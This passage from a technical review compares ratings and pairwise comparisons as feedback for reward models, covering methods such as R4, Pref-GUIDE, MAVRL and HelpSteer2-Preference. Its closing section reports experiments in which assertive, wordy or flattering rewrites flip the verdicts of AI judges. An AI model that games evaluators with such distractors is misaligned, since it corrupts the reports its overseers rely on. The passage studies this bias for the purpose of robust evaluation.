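In questionnaires, participants said comparing clips was more demanding and more frustrating than rating them, and they thought they did the task better when rating. Cheetah clips were often so similar that a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. But participants were evenly split on which method they liked more.

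Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. The two findings are compatible, because a judgement can be comfortable to give and still be inconsistent. Calling a clip good or bad is also about the easiest kind of rating, so the answers may not carry over to a seven- or ten-point scale.

### R4 and the order of the classes

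White and colleagues' loss pulls the predicted reward of every clip in a class toward the middle of that class, even though some of those clips are better than others. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* proposes a method, R4, that uses only the order of the classes. At each training step, R4 takes one clip from every class, predicts each clip's total reward and ranks the predictions. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's predicted rank and the rank of its class.

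Suppose three clips belong to classes 1, 2 and 0, where 2 is the best, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

$$\frac{(0-1)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (1-0)^2}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

To reduce it, the model has to swap the first and third clips. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so they don't show how to adjust the predictions during training. R4 instead uses soft ranks, which change gradually with the predictions. For predictions of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the soft ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

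The paper proves that, with exact ranks and error-free ratings, the loss is zero if and only if the reward function puts clips from different classes in the right order. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 only mark places in that order, so the loss would be the same if the rater thought the best class was a hundred times as valuable as the next. R4 therefore discards how much better one class is than another, which is the information that is supposed to make ratings superior to comparisons.

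Rating clips is still an efficient way to order them. A rater who sorts 100 clips into five classes of 20 puts 4,000 pairs in order with 100 judgements, whereas 100 comparisons directly order only 100 pairs. Sorting works only if the rater keeps to the same standard throughout.

The paper tests R4 on six control tasks with simulated raters, comparing it with White and colleagues' method and three methods that learn from comparisons. Of these three, PEBBLE updates the rewards assigned to past experience whenever the reward model changes, SURF adds artificially varied copies of the data, and QPA selects clips close to the agent's current behaviour for comparison. The table shows the programmed reward at the end of training, averaged over five runs, out of a maximum of 1,000.

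| Task | R4 (ratings) | White and colleagues (ratings) | PEBBLE (comparisons) | SURF (comparisons) | QPA (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
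| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 beats all three comparison methods on every task. On the first task, R4 produced the best result and the other rating method the worst, so the choice of loss mattered more than the choice between ratings and comparisons. White and colleagues had found that their method could beat comparisons on Walker, but here it does much worse.

The budget in this experiment counts a comparison of two clips as one query, so with the same budget a person would watch twice as many clips for PEBBLE, SURF or QPA as for R4. If it had counted clips instead, the comparison methods would have received half as many judgements, and R4's lead would probably have been larger.

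The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports that R4 learned significantly faster than all the alternatives on three tasks, but its own tables and significance threshold support this only for the standing Humanoid. If R4 is compared with just the three comparison methods, the claim also holds for the running Quadruped. The tests of final reward give stronger results, but they appear to treat about 50 measurements per method as independent, although there were only five training runs.

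Eight people also rated clips for R4, seven of them for a robot arm called Reacher and six for Hopper. They could choose how many classes to use and used between 4 and 12. R4 again did better than White and colleagues' older loss when both learned from the same 100 ratings per person. On Hopper, which had to hop forward this time, the average reward was 1,410 for R4 and 724 for the older loss.

Participants found rating easy, putting their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is the heaviest. None of them made comparisons, so the study doesn't show whether comparing would have been harder.

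### What simulated raters leave out

In the six-task experiment, the simulated rater used the programmed reward to sort clips into 10 to 17 classes without error. Each rating could therefore give up to about four bits of information, compared with one for a choice between two clips. The experiment thus tests whether an exact rating on a fine scale is more useful than an exact comparison. Human raters make errors, and White and colleagues' test suggests that they may struggle with as few as eight classes.

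*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, with 10,000 judgements of each kind. These included ratings from 1 to 10, fitted with squared error, and comparisons, fitted with the Bradley-Terry model. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments.

The most reliable kind of feedback was what Metz and colleagues call descriptive feedback. Their software sorted all the steps into 10,000 groups of similar situations and actions, and the simulated rater gave each group's average programmed reward. This nearly gives the learner the reward function, so a person who could supply all 10,000 averages would have little need for a reward model.

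Metz and colleagues also added random noise to the clips' programmed rewards and had the simulated rater compare the noisy values. With more noise, the rewards learned from both ratings and comparisons moved further from the programmed reward. But this design assumes that people compare two clips by scoring each one first, which Shah and colleagues' experiments with crowd workers contradict. If direct comparisons are less noisy than comparisons made by subtracting scores, the simulation underestimates their accuracy.

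None of this noise is bias, because a simulated rater never prefers a dramatic movement to an effective one and doesn't become stricter as the agent improves. R4's appendix shows that when ratings contain errors, the loss fits the average rating of each clip, so R4 recovers the right order as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. Ji and colleagues made the same assumption in their proofs about bent scales, and a rater who likes dramatic movements violates it. Experiments with simulated raters can therefore measure how much information a kind of feedback contains and how well a learning method uses it, but not whether people's comparisons are less biased than their ratings.

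Human judgements can also be better than the programmed reward. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot called Ant was standing upright. Ant learned more from the contractors than from a simulated rater that followed the programmed reward perfectly, because the contractors' preference for standing upright helped it learn.

The reward an agent earns is an imperfect measure of what it learned from the feedback. Metz and colleagues found that in the Ant task, the learned rewards closely followed the programmed reward, but the agents still performed poorly. In the Humanoid task, the match was worse, yet some agents came close to expert performance.

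### Live scores turned into comparisons

R4 assumes that a clip in class 3 is better than one in class 2, even if the rater judged them at opposite ends of a session. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) drops this assumption. It uses data from 50 people who watched agents learn three video games and continuously scored the agents' behaviour between −1 and 1. After 5 or 10 minutes, a reward model trained on each person's scores replaced them. The earlier system, GUIDE, trained this model to predict the scores directly.

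People often gave very different scores at different times to clips that looked almost identical. Ji and Chen think this is because people expect more as the agent improves. Someone might give an agent 0.6 for exploring a maze in the first minute but 0.1 for the same behaviour in the ninth, when it should be heading for the treasure. A model that predicts scores would output a value in between, which is wrong for both periods.

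Pref-GUIDE compares only scores that a person gave within five seconds of each other. Each five-second window contains ten scored clips, which make 45 pairs. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. Pref-GUIDE then fits a Bradley-Terry model to these pairs. A change in the person's standards over several minutes has almost no effect, because both scores in a pair were given at nearly the same time.

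With data from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, the converted comparisons produced better agents than the direct scores in all three games. With data from all 50 people, the comparisons produced better agents in two games but slightly worse ones in the third, Find Treasure. Converting scores into comparisons therefore helps when people's standards drift, but it can't correct for careless scoring.

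This is direct evidence against the common view, because the comparisons were derived from the same scores they outperformed. They contained no new information but were easier to use correctly. The sizes of the score differences may still have been useful, though. Subtracting each window's average score would also remove the drift while keeping those sizes, but none of Ji and Chen's baselines does this. Performance dropped when they removed the windows and compared scores from any two moments, so at least part of the benefit came from comparing nearby scores rather than from comparison alone.

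A second version combines the 50 people's reward models. Each model votes on which of two clips is better, and the share of votes becomes the label for training a new model. This version did best in all three games, both for the top 15 and for everyone. In Find Treasure and a game of hide-and-seek, it beat a reward that experts designed by hand. Much of the gain may come from averaging over many people, which would also be possible with models that predict scores. Voting can't remove a bias that most voters share.

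### Combining ratings and comparisons

If ratings and comparisons have different weaknesses, a learner might do best with both. Metz and colleagues tried the simplest way to combine them, training a separate reward model on each of their six kinds of feedback and averaging the predictions. The average did as well as the best single kind of feedback on one robot, but no better than a typical single kind on another.

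*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz et al., 2026) instead fits one reward function to all the feedback at once. It uses a separate formula for each kind of feedback to calculate how likely a judgement is under a given reward function. Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, and ratings follow a similar model in which the rater perceives the reward with some noise and reports the class it falls into. Multiplying these probabilities measures how well a reward function explains all the judgements, so the developer doesn't have to decide how much weight to give ratings relative to comparisons.

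With simulated raters, adding ratings to comparisons seemed to help a lot. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a nearly optimal one 100, the result rose from 59 to 92 in a small grid world with a cliff, and from 48 to 73 in a lunar-landing game. But the learner with both kinds of feedback also had twice as many judgements. Baur and colleagues repeated the test with a fixed total, which was 256 judgements for the lunar lander and 64 for everything else:

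| Task | Comparisons only | Ratings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world with a cliff | 59.0 | 61.6 | 64.9 |
| Grid world with sparse rewards | 70.0 | 64.7 | 58.8 |
| Grid world with a trap | 74.5 | 59.2 | 75.5 |
| Acrobot | 98.3 | 99.8 | 97.5 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar lander | 47.5 | 56.6 | 41.2 |

Neither ratings nor comparisons work better overall, and mixing them is about as likely to hurt as to help. Most of the differences are too small to interpret. Scores also changed between the first test and the second, which Baur and colleagues ran after tuning the settings again. In the cliff world, learning from 64 ratings gave a score of 41 in the first test and 62 in the second. On Acrobot, a swinging double pendulum, learning from 256 comparisons gave a score of 74 in the first test, while learning from only 64 gave 98 in the second.

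A better reason to combine them may be to limit the harm when one of them is unreliable. Baur and colleagues made the simulated comparisons almost random while the learner still assumed a reliable rater, and in another test they added heavy noise to the ratings. A learner that also had the other kinds of feedback, including expert demonstrations and signals to stop a bad run, kept at least 90% of its performance in both cases. When they corrupted the demonstrations instead, its performance fell by half or more in two of the grid worlds. The corruption was random in all these tests, so they don't show what happens when the same bias affects both a person's ratings and their comparisons.

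## Reward models for language models trained on both kinds of data

Testing ratings against comparisons in chatbot training requires both kinds of judgement on the same answers. No public dataset had both when Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA began *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their team had already released HelpSteer2, which contains ratings of two answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. They added people's comparisons of the same pairs and trained reward models on both kinds of data.

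### How annotators judged the pairs

Each annotator saw a prompt and two answers. They first rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie. Three to five annotators judged most pairs.

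Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair on a scale from −3 to 3. They dropped 10% of pairs because the three judgements were still too far apart and another 22% because the average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs.

The cleaning raised Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, from 0.489 for the raw comparisons to 0.878 for the final ones. The helpfulness ratings had a kappa of 0.791, but the higher figure for comparisons doesn't show that people compare more reliably than they rate. Keeping the most similar judgements raises agreement however careful the annotators are. Dropping near-ties raises it too, because a pair often averaged zero when annotators disagreed about it. The ratings also had their outliers removed, but no near-ties, so it is fairer to compare their kappa with the 0.843 for comparisons before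 Wang and colleagues dropped the near-ties.

The two kinds of judgement mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons can separate answers that a five-point scale rates the same. Some of this consistency may come from the instructions, which told annotators to choose the shorter answer if the two were otherwise tied.

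Annotators favoured the second answer by similar margins in comparisons and ratings. They preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and they rated the second more helpful in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or annotators may have favoured whichever answer they read last.

### Three losses for graded comparisons

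The usual logistic loss ignores how much better the chosen answer is. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using this information. Let $\Delta$ be the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, and let $m$ be 1, 2 or 3 for slightly better, better or much better:

$$\text{plain: } -\log\sigma(\Delta) \qquad \text{margin: } -\log\sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad \text{weighted: } -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

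The margin loss, which Meta introduced for Llama 2, pushes the model to put a larger gap between answers when the preference is strong. The weighted loss has the same effect as copying a pair into the dataset $m$ times. These are the penalties in four cases:

| Model's gap $\Delta$ | Annotators' label | Plain | Margin | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Much better | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
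| 1 | Slightly better | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| −3 | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the second row, the model has the order right, but the margin loss is still large. The weighted loss is largest when the model gets a strong preference backwards.

The margin loss and the weighted loss can also rank two answers differently. Suppose 60 annotators call one explanation of the blue sky slightly better, and 40 call the other much better. The plain loss fits a reward gap of $\ln(60/40)$, or 0.41, in favour of the majority's choice. The margin loss gives almost the same gap, 0.40, because the gradient from each judgement with respect to the gap is at most 1 in size, however strong the preference. The weighted loss counts each strong preference three times, so the minority outweighs the majority by 120 to 60, and the fitted gap is 0.69 in favour of the minority's choice.

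The weighted loss can therefore recover some of the strength of preference that plain comparisons leave out, but it depends on an arbitrary choice to count one strong preference as much as three slight ones. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues averaged the annotators' judgements of each pair before training, so the loss can only trade off preferences across similar pairs, not between annotators on the same pair.

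### The scores on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues trained all their reward models from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and tested them on RewardBench. Each of its 2,985 items has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and a model gets an item right if it gives the better answer the higher reward. The overall score averages the accuracy in four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

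| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then the same ratings converted to weighted comparisons | 92.9 |
| Weighted comparisons, then helpfulness ratings | 92.2 |

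After a further adjustment of its weights, the best model scored 94.1 and ranked above more than 140 others on the public leaderboard on 1 October 2024. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format of the data "does not matter too much" as long as the loss uses all the information in it.

That conclusion has two limits. First, annotators rated each answer with the other one in view, so they could compare the two while rating. Second, the comparisons that matched the ratings included a numerical strength of preference, whereas the common view is about choices without strengths. Models trained on those choices scored 1.5 points below models trained on ratings, doing worse on safety (90.5 against 94.6) but better on reasoning (97.9 against 95.8).

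The ratings covered all of HelpSteer2, while the comparisons left out about 30% of the pairs because annotators disagreed on them. This filtering made the remaining comparisons cleaner. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs on which judgements varied widely, their combined model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, so cleaning the data mattered about as much as the choice of format.

Several differences in the table are too small to interpret. The 0.3-point gap between ratings and weighted comparisons is effectively a tie, and the gain from combining them is only suggestive. A score of 93% on 2,985 items has a standard error of about half a point. For each method, Wang and colleagues also evaluated up to four saved versions of the model and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, so they used the same benchmark to select the models and to measure them. They trained on the ratings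 twice and the comparisons once, because a second pass over the comparisons caused overfitting. They later learned that 42 training prompts shared phrases with the benchmark, and retraining without those prompts lowered a score of 93.7 to 93.3.

The evidence is clearer that ratings are a poor substitute for comparisons when the training method needs pairs. Models trained with DPO on the purpose-made comparisons scored 52.8 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, and 40.4 on AlpacaEval 2. Those trained on ratings converted into comparisons scored 47.7 and 32.6. Conversion usually helped in Ji and Chen's video games because it removed the effect of shifts in raters' standards over time, but HelpSteer2's annotators rated both answers together, so their standards had little chance to shift. DPO also couldn't learn anything from pairs with equal ratings.

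Ratings have one practical advantage regardless of the benchmark results. The helpfulness model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4, and a 4 means a perfectly helpful answer to any prompt. The best comparison-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are only meaningful relative to other answers to the same prompt. A developer can therefore use a cut-off score to discard every poor answer from a dataset with the ratings model, but not with the comparison-trained model.

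### Different people, different formats

HelpSteer2's annotators rated and compared answers in one sitting. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) gave the two tasks to separate groups of 13 Mechanical Turk workers. One group rated single answers from 1 to 7, and the other chose between two answers or declared a tie. For 500 pairs of answers, Bansal and colleagues combined three judgements in each format and checked whether the ratings implied the same result as the comparisons. They also had GPT-3.5 do both tasks for about 42,000 pairs.

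| Result of the two formats | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and preferences disagree in about 60% of cases, but most of these disagreements involve a tie. Reversals, where the two formats give opposite winners, are much rarer overall but still common among the pairs where both formats produced a winner. They occurred in 34% of those pairs for people and 38% for GPT-3.5, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

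Much of the disagreement between people's ratings and comparisons may have little to do with the format. Bansal and colleagues also checked one worker's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agree 63% of the time, so changing the format caused about as much disagreement as changing the person. The format may still have some effect, since the ratings and comparisons each combined three judgements, which should have made them more stable than one worker's.

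GPT-3.5 made all the judgements itself, so different tastes can't explain its contradictions. It rated most answers 5 or 6, which left 57% of the pairs tied by rating. GPT-4 contradicted itself in 50% of cases, plus or minus 4 percentage points.

The workers' explanations suggest that people can also apply different standards when rating answers than when comparing them. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with a long list of rules. Raters gave one answer a 4 and the other a 2 because the second broke more of the rules. But two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the lower-rated one, and one of them called the higher-rated answer boring. If the rules matter most, the comparison was more biased than the ratings here.

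Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings of answers shown in pairs, as in HelpSteer2. In 58% of cases, the results differed from those obtained when annotators rated one answer at a time. So the near-tie in HelpSteer2-Preference may not carry over to projects in which annotators rate one answer at a time.

### Judges who use the same format

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. The chatbot Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People judged the selected answers against answers from an older OpenAI model, some by comparing and some by rating. The table shows how much higher, in percentage points, the win rate of each reward model's selections was than that of a randomly chosen Alpaca answer.

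| Reward model trained on | Judges compare | Judges rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that an evaluation favours the model trained on the same kind of feedback the judges give. The human results support this only for comparisons, where the comparison-trained model has a clear lead. When judges rate responses, the ratings-trained model leads by 0.7 points (last column), which could easily be due to chance.

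With GPT-3.5 as the judge and a smaller reward model, the winner changed with the evaluation method. The model trained on ratings won 47.7% to 42.0% when the judge rated answers, and the model trained on comparisons won 47.3% to 43.9% when the judge compared them. The pattern persisted when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings to pairs and used the same loss for both models, so the judgements themselves seem to cause it. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training data, so it may well have favoured answers chosen by its own earlier standards.

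The comparison model's lead in the first column is also not a fair measure of how much each comparison is worth, because the two models learned from different amounts of data. The comparison model learned from 46,500 judgements that cost \$600, and the ratings model learned from 24,600 that cost \$150.

RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, so by this reasoning it should favour models trained on comparisons. Models trained on HelpSteer2's ratings still did at least as well. The ratings may be better training data than that score suggests, or annotators may have judged the answers against each other because they rated them side by side.

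### Whether the Bradley-Terry loss is needed

The Bradley-Terry loss trains a reward model to estimate how often each answer would win, as well as which one is better. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that many uses require only the correct order. For example, a developer who generates 500 answers and keeps the best one could use any increasing function of the true reward, because it would put the answers in the same order.

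One proposal is to train an ordinary classifier as the reward model. If answer A beats answer B, the two become separate training examples, with A labeled "won" and B labeled "lost". The classifier takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won, and the log odds of its prediction serve as the reward. Training doesn't require pairs, so developers can use standard tools such as decision trees. The method estimates how often an answer beats a typical alternative, which is close to the Borda count. An answer's score can therefore depend on which other answers it was compared with.

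Sun and colleagues tested the idea in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets of chatbot conversations. An existing reward model provided the labels in place of human annotators, with error rates from 5% to 38%. The classifiers usually picked better answers than the Bradley-Terry model, and their performance dropped less as the error rate rose. The Bradley-Terry model did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Raw human comparisons probably contain more errors than that, since Bansal and colleagues' workers agreed with each other 62.7% of the time, although careful filtering could lower the error rate.

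The simulated annotator's errors followed the logistic curve in every run, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The model must therefore have performed worse because its loss function is harder to fit to limited, noisy data. The reward models were also small and worked from fixed numerical summaries of the answers, so full-sized language models might behave differently.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and models that have to trade one prompt off against another both depend on the size of the reward gaps, so a reward model that only ranks responses correctly is not enough.

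Sun and colleagues found a larger and more consistent improvement from changing the pairs so that the simulated annotator compared answers to different prompts, such as an explanation of why the sky is blue and a recipe. Rewards usually differ more across prompts than between two answers to the same prompt, so the annotator made fewer mistakes. The gain was largest when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. Such comparisons might also reveal something about how prompts differ in importance, but people may struggle to judge whether a recipe is better than an explanation.

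### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The choice of starting model can matter more than whether the data are ratings or comparisons. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues trained 40 language models, with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2's ratings and on its comparisons. Replacing Llama 3 with the best model of similar size improved RewardBench scores by 3% to 14%, whereas ratings beat plain comparisons by only 1.5 points in the 2024 test.

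*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) replaces the hand-picked numbers in the margin and weighted losses with learned thresholds. Suppose the threshold between "slightly better" and "better" is a reward gap of 1, and the one between "better" and "much better" is 3. If the model predicts a gap of 2, it assigns a probability of 46% to "better", 27% to "much better", and 27% to any weaker label. Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together to make the annotators' labels as likely as possible.

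They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, then tested them on RewardBench and a second benchmark, RM-Bench. Averaging their scores over the six combinations of model and dataset gives:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds, the same in both directions | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Weighted | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
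| Strength treated as a fixed probability | 73.8 | 59.9 |

Learned thresholds had the best score in 7 of the 12 individual tests, so they are a sensible default, though they did not consistently score best. The weighted loss beat the margin loss in five of six tests on RewardBench but did worse in four of six on RM-Bench. Wang and colleagues found that weighting is the better way to use preference strength, but these results show that this depends on the model and the benchmark.

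The learned thresholds can also correct for annotators misusing the rating scale. When Afsharrad and colleagues simulated this by shifting training labels by one level, the thresholds moved and the RewardBench score hardly changed, even with every label shifted. The thresholds can't correct for a bias toward long answers, because that bias changes the reward gap. Preference strength also remains hard to predict. On 448 test pairs, the model predicted the annotators' exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time.

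This experiment did not include a model trained on ratings, so the 2024 finding that ratings and strength-weighted comparisons perform similarly is still based mainly on one base model and one benchmark.

### Mixed formats in practice

Graded comparisons are now the most common format for collecting preferences, according to Lambert, although developers often keep only which response was preferred before training. The later experiments suggest that this discards useful information. *ResponseRank* (2025) infers the strength of a preference from data recorded alongside each choice, without asking annotators for it, so the method can use existing datasets.

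Other projects convert ratings into comparisons. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), each scientist rated five hypotheses. The researchers compared only hypotheses rated by the same scientist and used the difference in scores as a margin. This cancels out a scientist's general harshness but keeps the size of the gap between the two scores.

A reward model doesn't have to work in the same format as its training data. Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Wang and colleagues used annotators' explanations to train a model to write a comparison of two answers. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, below every model in their main comparison, while a version trained to name only the winner scored 90.0. They had just one small set of free-form explanations, so this is weak evidence against written reasoning in general. *PaTaRM* (2025)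 trains a language model on comparisons to judge single answers, so it doesn't need absolute labels. Its control is a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data, so the experiment compares kinds of reward model rather than kinds of human judgement.

During reinforcement learning, scoring answers one at a time takes less computation than comparing them. *RewardAnything* (2025) gives the example of a method that generates ten answers to every prompt. A model that scores answers has to make ten judgements, while one that compares them may need 45 to cover every pair. A knockout tournament would take only nine comparisons, but it would find only the best answer, and the method needs a reward for all ten.

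## Experiments on bias when AI models do the judging

Language models now do much of the judging that human labelers used to do. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *RankJudge* that developers use AI judges to score training data, approve releases and rank versions of a model. An AI judge can score one answer at a time (pointwise or absolute judging) or compare two answers (pairwise judging). In theory, a judge's bias toward a confident tone doesn't cancel out when it compares answers, and experiments with AI judges suggest that comparing can even make the bias worse.

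### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested AI judges with distractor features. A distractor feature changes an answer without changing how well it meets the criterion in the judge's instructions. Let $y$ be an answer to prompt $x$, $y_f$ the same answer with the feature added, $p$ the criterion and $R$ the judge's verdict. The distractor has misled the judge if

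$$R(y \mid x, p) \neq R(y_f \mid x, p) \quad \text{although} \quad p(y) = p(y_f)$$

Tripathi and colleagues used three distractors: an assertive tone, long and complicated wording, and flattery or excessive agreeableness. For example, if the judge only has to check that an explanation of why the sky is blue has three paragraphs, changing "probably" to "unquestionably" should make no difference.

The judges were two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 70 billion parameters, and two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 72 billion. For pairwise verdicts, a judge compared each pair of answers in both orders and could choose either answer or a tie. For absolute scores, it rated a single answer from 1 to 7, and the software averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each.

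One experiment used MT-Bench, which has 80 questions with answers from six chatbots. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which answer each judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini add a distractor to the losing answer without changing its facts, and ran the judge again. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the altered answer.

The other experiment used 400 prompts that each combine a question with three formatting rules, such as a required number of paragraphs. Software can check these rules, so Tripathi and colleagues could make sure that the answers with and without a distractor followed all of them. They told the judges to consider only the formatting, so the correct verdict was a tie.

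| Judge | Flips, absolute | Flips, pairwise | Ties, absolute | Ties, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 9% | 33% | 85% | 2% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 9% | 38% | 93% | 3% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10% | 38% | 87% | 7% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 9% | 32% | 88% | 7% |

On average, pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases and absolute scores changed in about 9%. All three distractors had nearly the same effect. Some flips may reflect real improvement, since o3-mini writes better than some of the old chatbots whose answers it edited. The experiment had no neutral rewrite as a control to test this.

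These two tests also favour an insensitive judge. One that gave every answer a 5 would get a perfect result on both, because it would never flip and would always declare a tie. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also tested the two larger judges with answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting rules, and made only these worse answers more assertive.

Without the assertive tone, both formats usually identified the better answer, especially when the worse one broke several rules. Adding the tone sharply reduced pairwise accuracy for answers that broke one or two rules, but hardly changed the accuracy of absolute scores. The absolute scores were therefore sensitive enough to reflect a broken rule, at least on this task.

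In another test, Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots by pairwise judging and by absolute scoring, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots in each ranking more assertive. Those chatbots climbed considerably under pairwise judging and moved less under absolute scoring. But the three lowest under absolute scoring included GPT-4, by far the strongest of the six. Unless that is an error in the paper, the absolute ranking changed less but was wrong from the start.

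### Judging each answer alone first

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better format, comparison or rating, depends on the answers being judged. They used 319 adversarial pairs from the LLMBar dataset, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. They also used 1,131 human judgements of ordinary answers from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label. PREPAIR is Jeong and colleagues' method for combining the two formats.

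| Judge | Adversarial: pointwise | Adversarial: pairwise | Adversarial: PREPAIR | Ordinary: pointwise | Ordinary: pairwise | Ordinary: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 36% | 54% | 52% | 61% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 78% | 62% | 67% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 81% | 55% | 68% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 86% | 52% | 69% | 70% |

Pointwise judging did better on every adversarial test here and worse on every ordinary one. With pairwise judging, GPT-3.5 did worse on the adversarial pairs than a coin toss would have, so the attractive answers systematically misled it. For GPT-4o, the gap between the formats was only six pairs out of 319. (The paper also tested a small Llama 3.1 model but gives two different pairwise results for it, one of them equal to its pointwise result.)

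The pointwise scores on ordinary answers were whole numbers, so ties may have lowered their accuracy. Jeong and colleagues checked this on 358 other pairs with probability-weighted scores, which rarely tie. Pairwise judging was still 4 to 12 percentage points more accurate.

The researchers also had a judge explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, and read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaw in the answer it then chose. In another case, a prompt asked for an example illustrating artificial intelligence. GPT-3.5 chose a list of applications over a single example, a robot vacuum cleaner, because the list was more comprehensive.

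In PREPAIR, the judge analyses each answer without seeing the other, then receives both answers and both analyses and picks a winner. On the robot vacuum prompt, GPT-3.5 now noted that the list didn't follow the instruction and chose the single example.

When Jeong and colleagues instead had the judge write both analyses while seeing both answers, GPT-3.5 scored 38% on the adversarial pairs, compared with 54% for PREPAIR. For GPT-4o, the two versions scored the same. PREPAIR needs an extra call to the judge for each answer, but a developer can reuse the analysis whenever that answer appears in another comparison. PREPAIR also lost about 3 points on ordinary answers with GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

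### Magnified differences and rounded scores

Jeong and colleagues compare the bias to a job interview. An employer choosing between two engineers may pick the more fluent speaker, even if the other has better technical skills, because fluency is the easiest difference to notice. An employer who meets only one candidate can't make that comparison and has to check the candidate's skills against the job. Similarly, seeing two answers side by side draws attention to any visible difference between them, relevant or not.

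Rounding could produce part of the same pattern without magnification. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points for an assertive tone, and two answers differ only in tone. If the judge compares them, the assertive answer always wins. If it scores each answer separately and rounds to whole numbers, the two scores are the same about 70% of the time. In the other 30%, the assertive answer gets an extra point, so its average score still rises by 0.3. A reward model trained on many such scores would learn the whole bias. The high tie rates in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment therefore don't prove that the judges were less biased when scoring.

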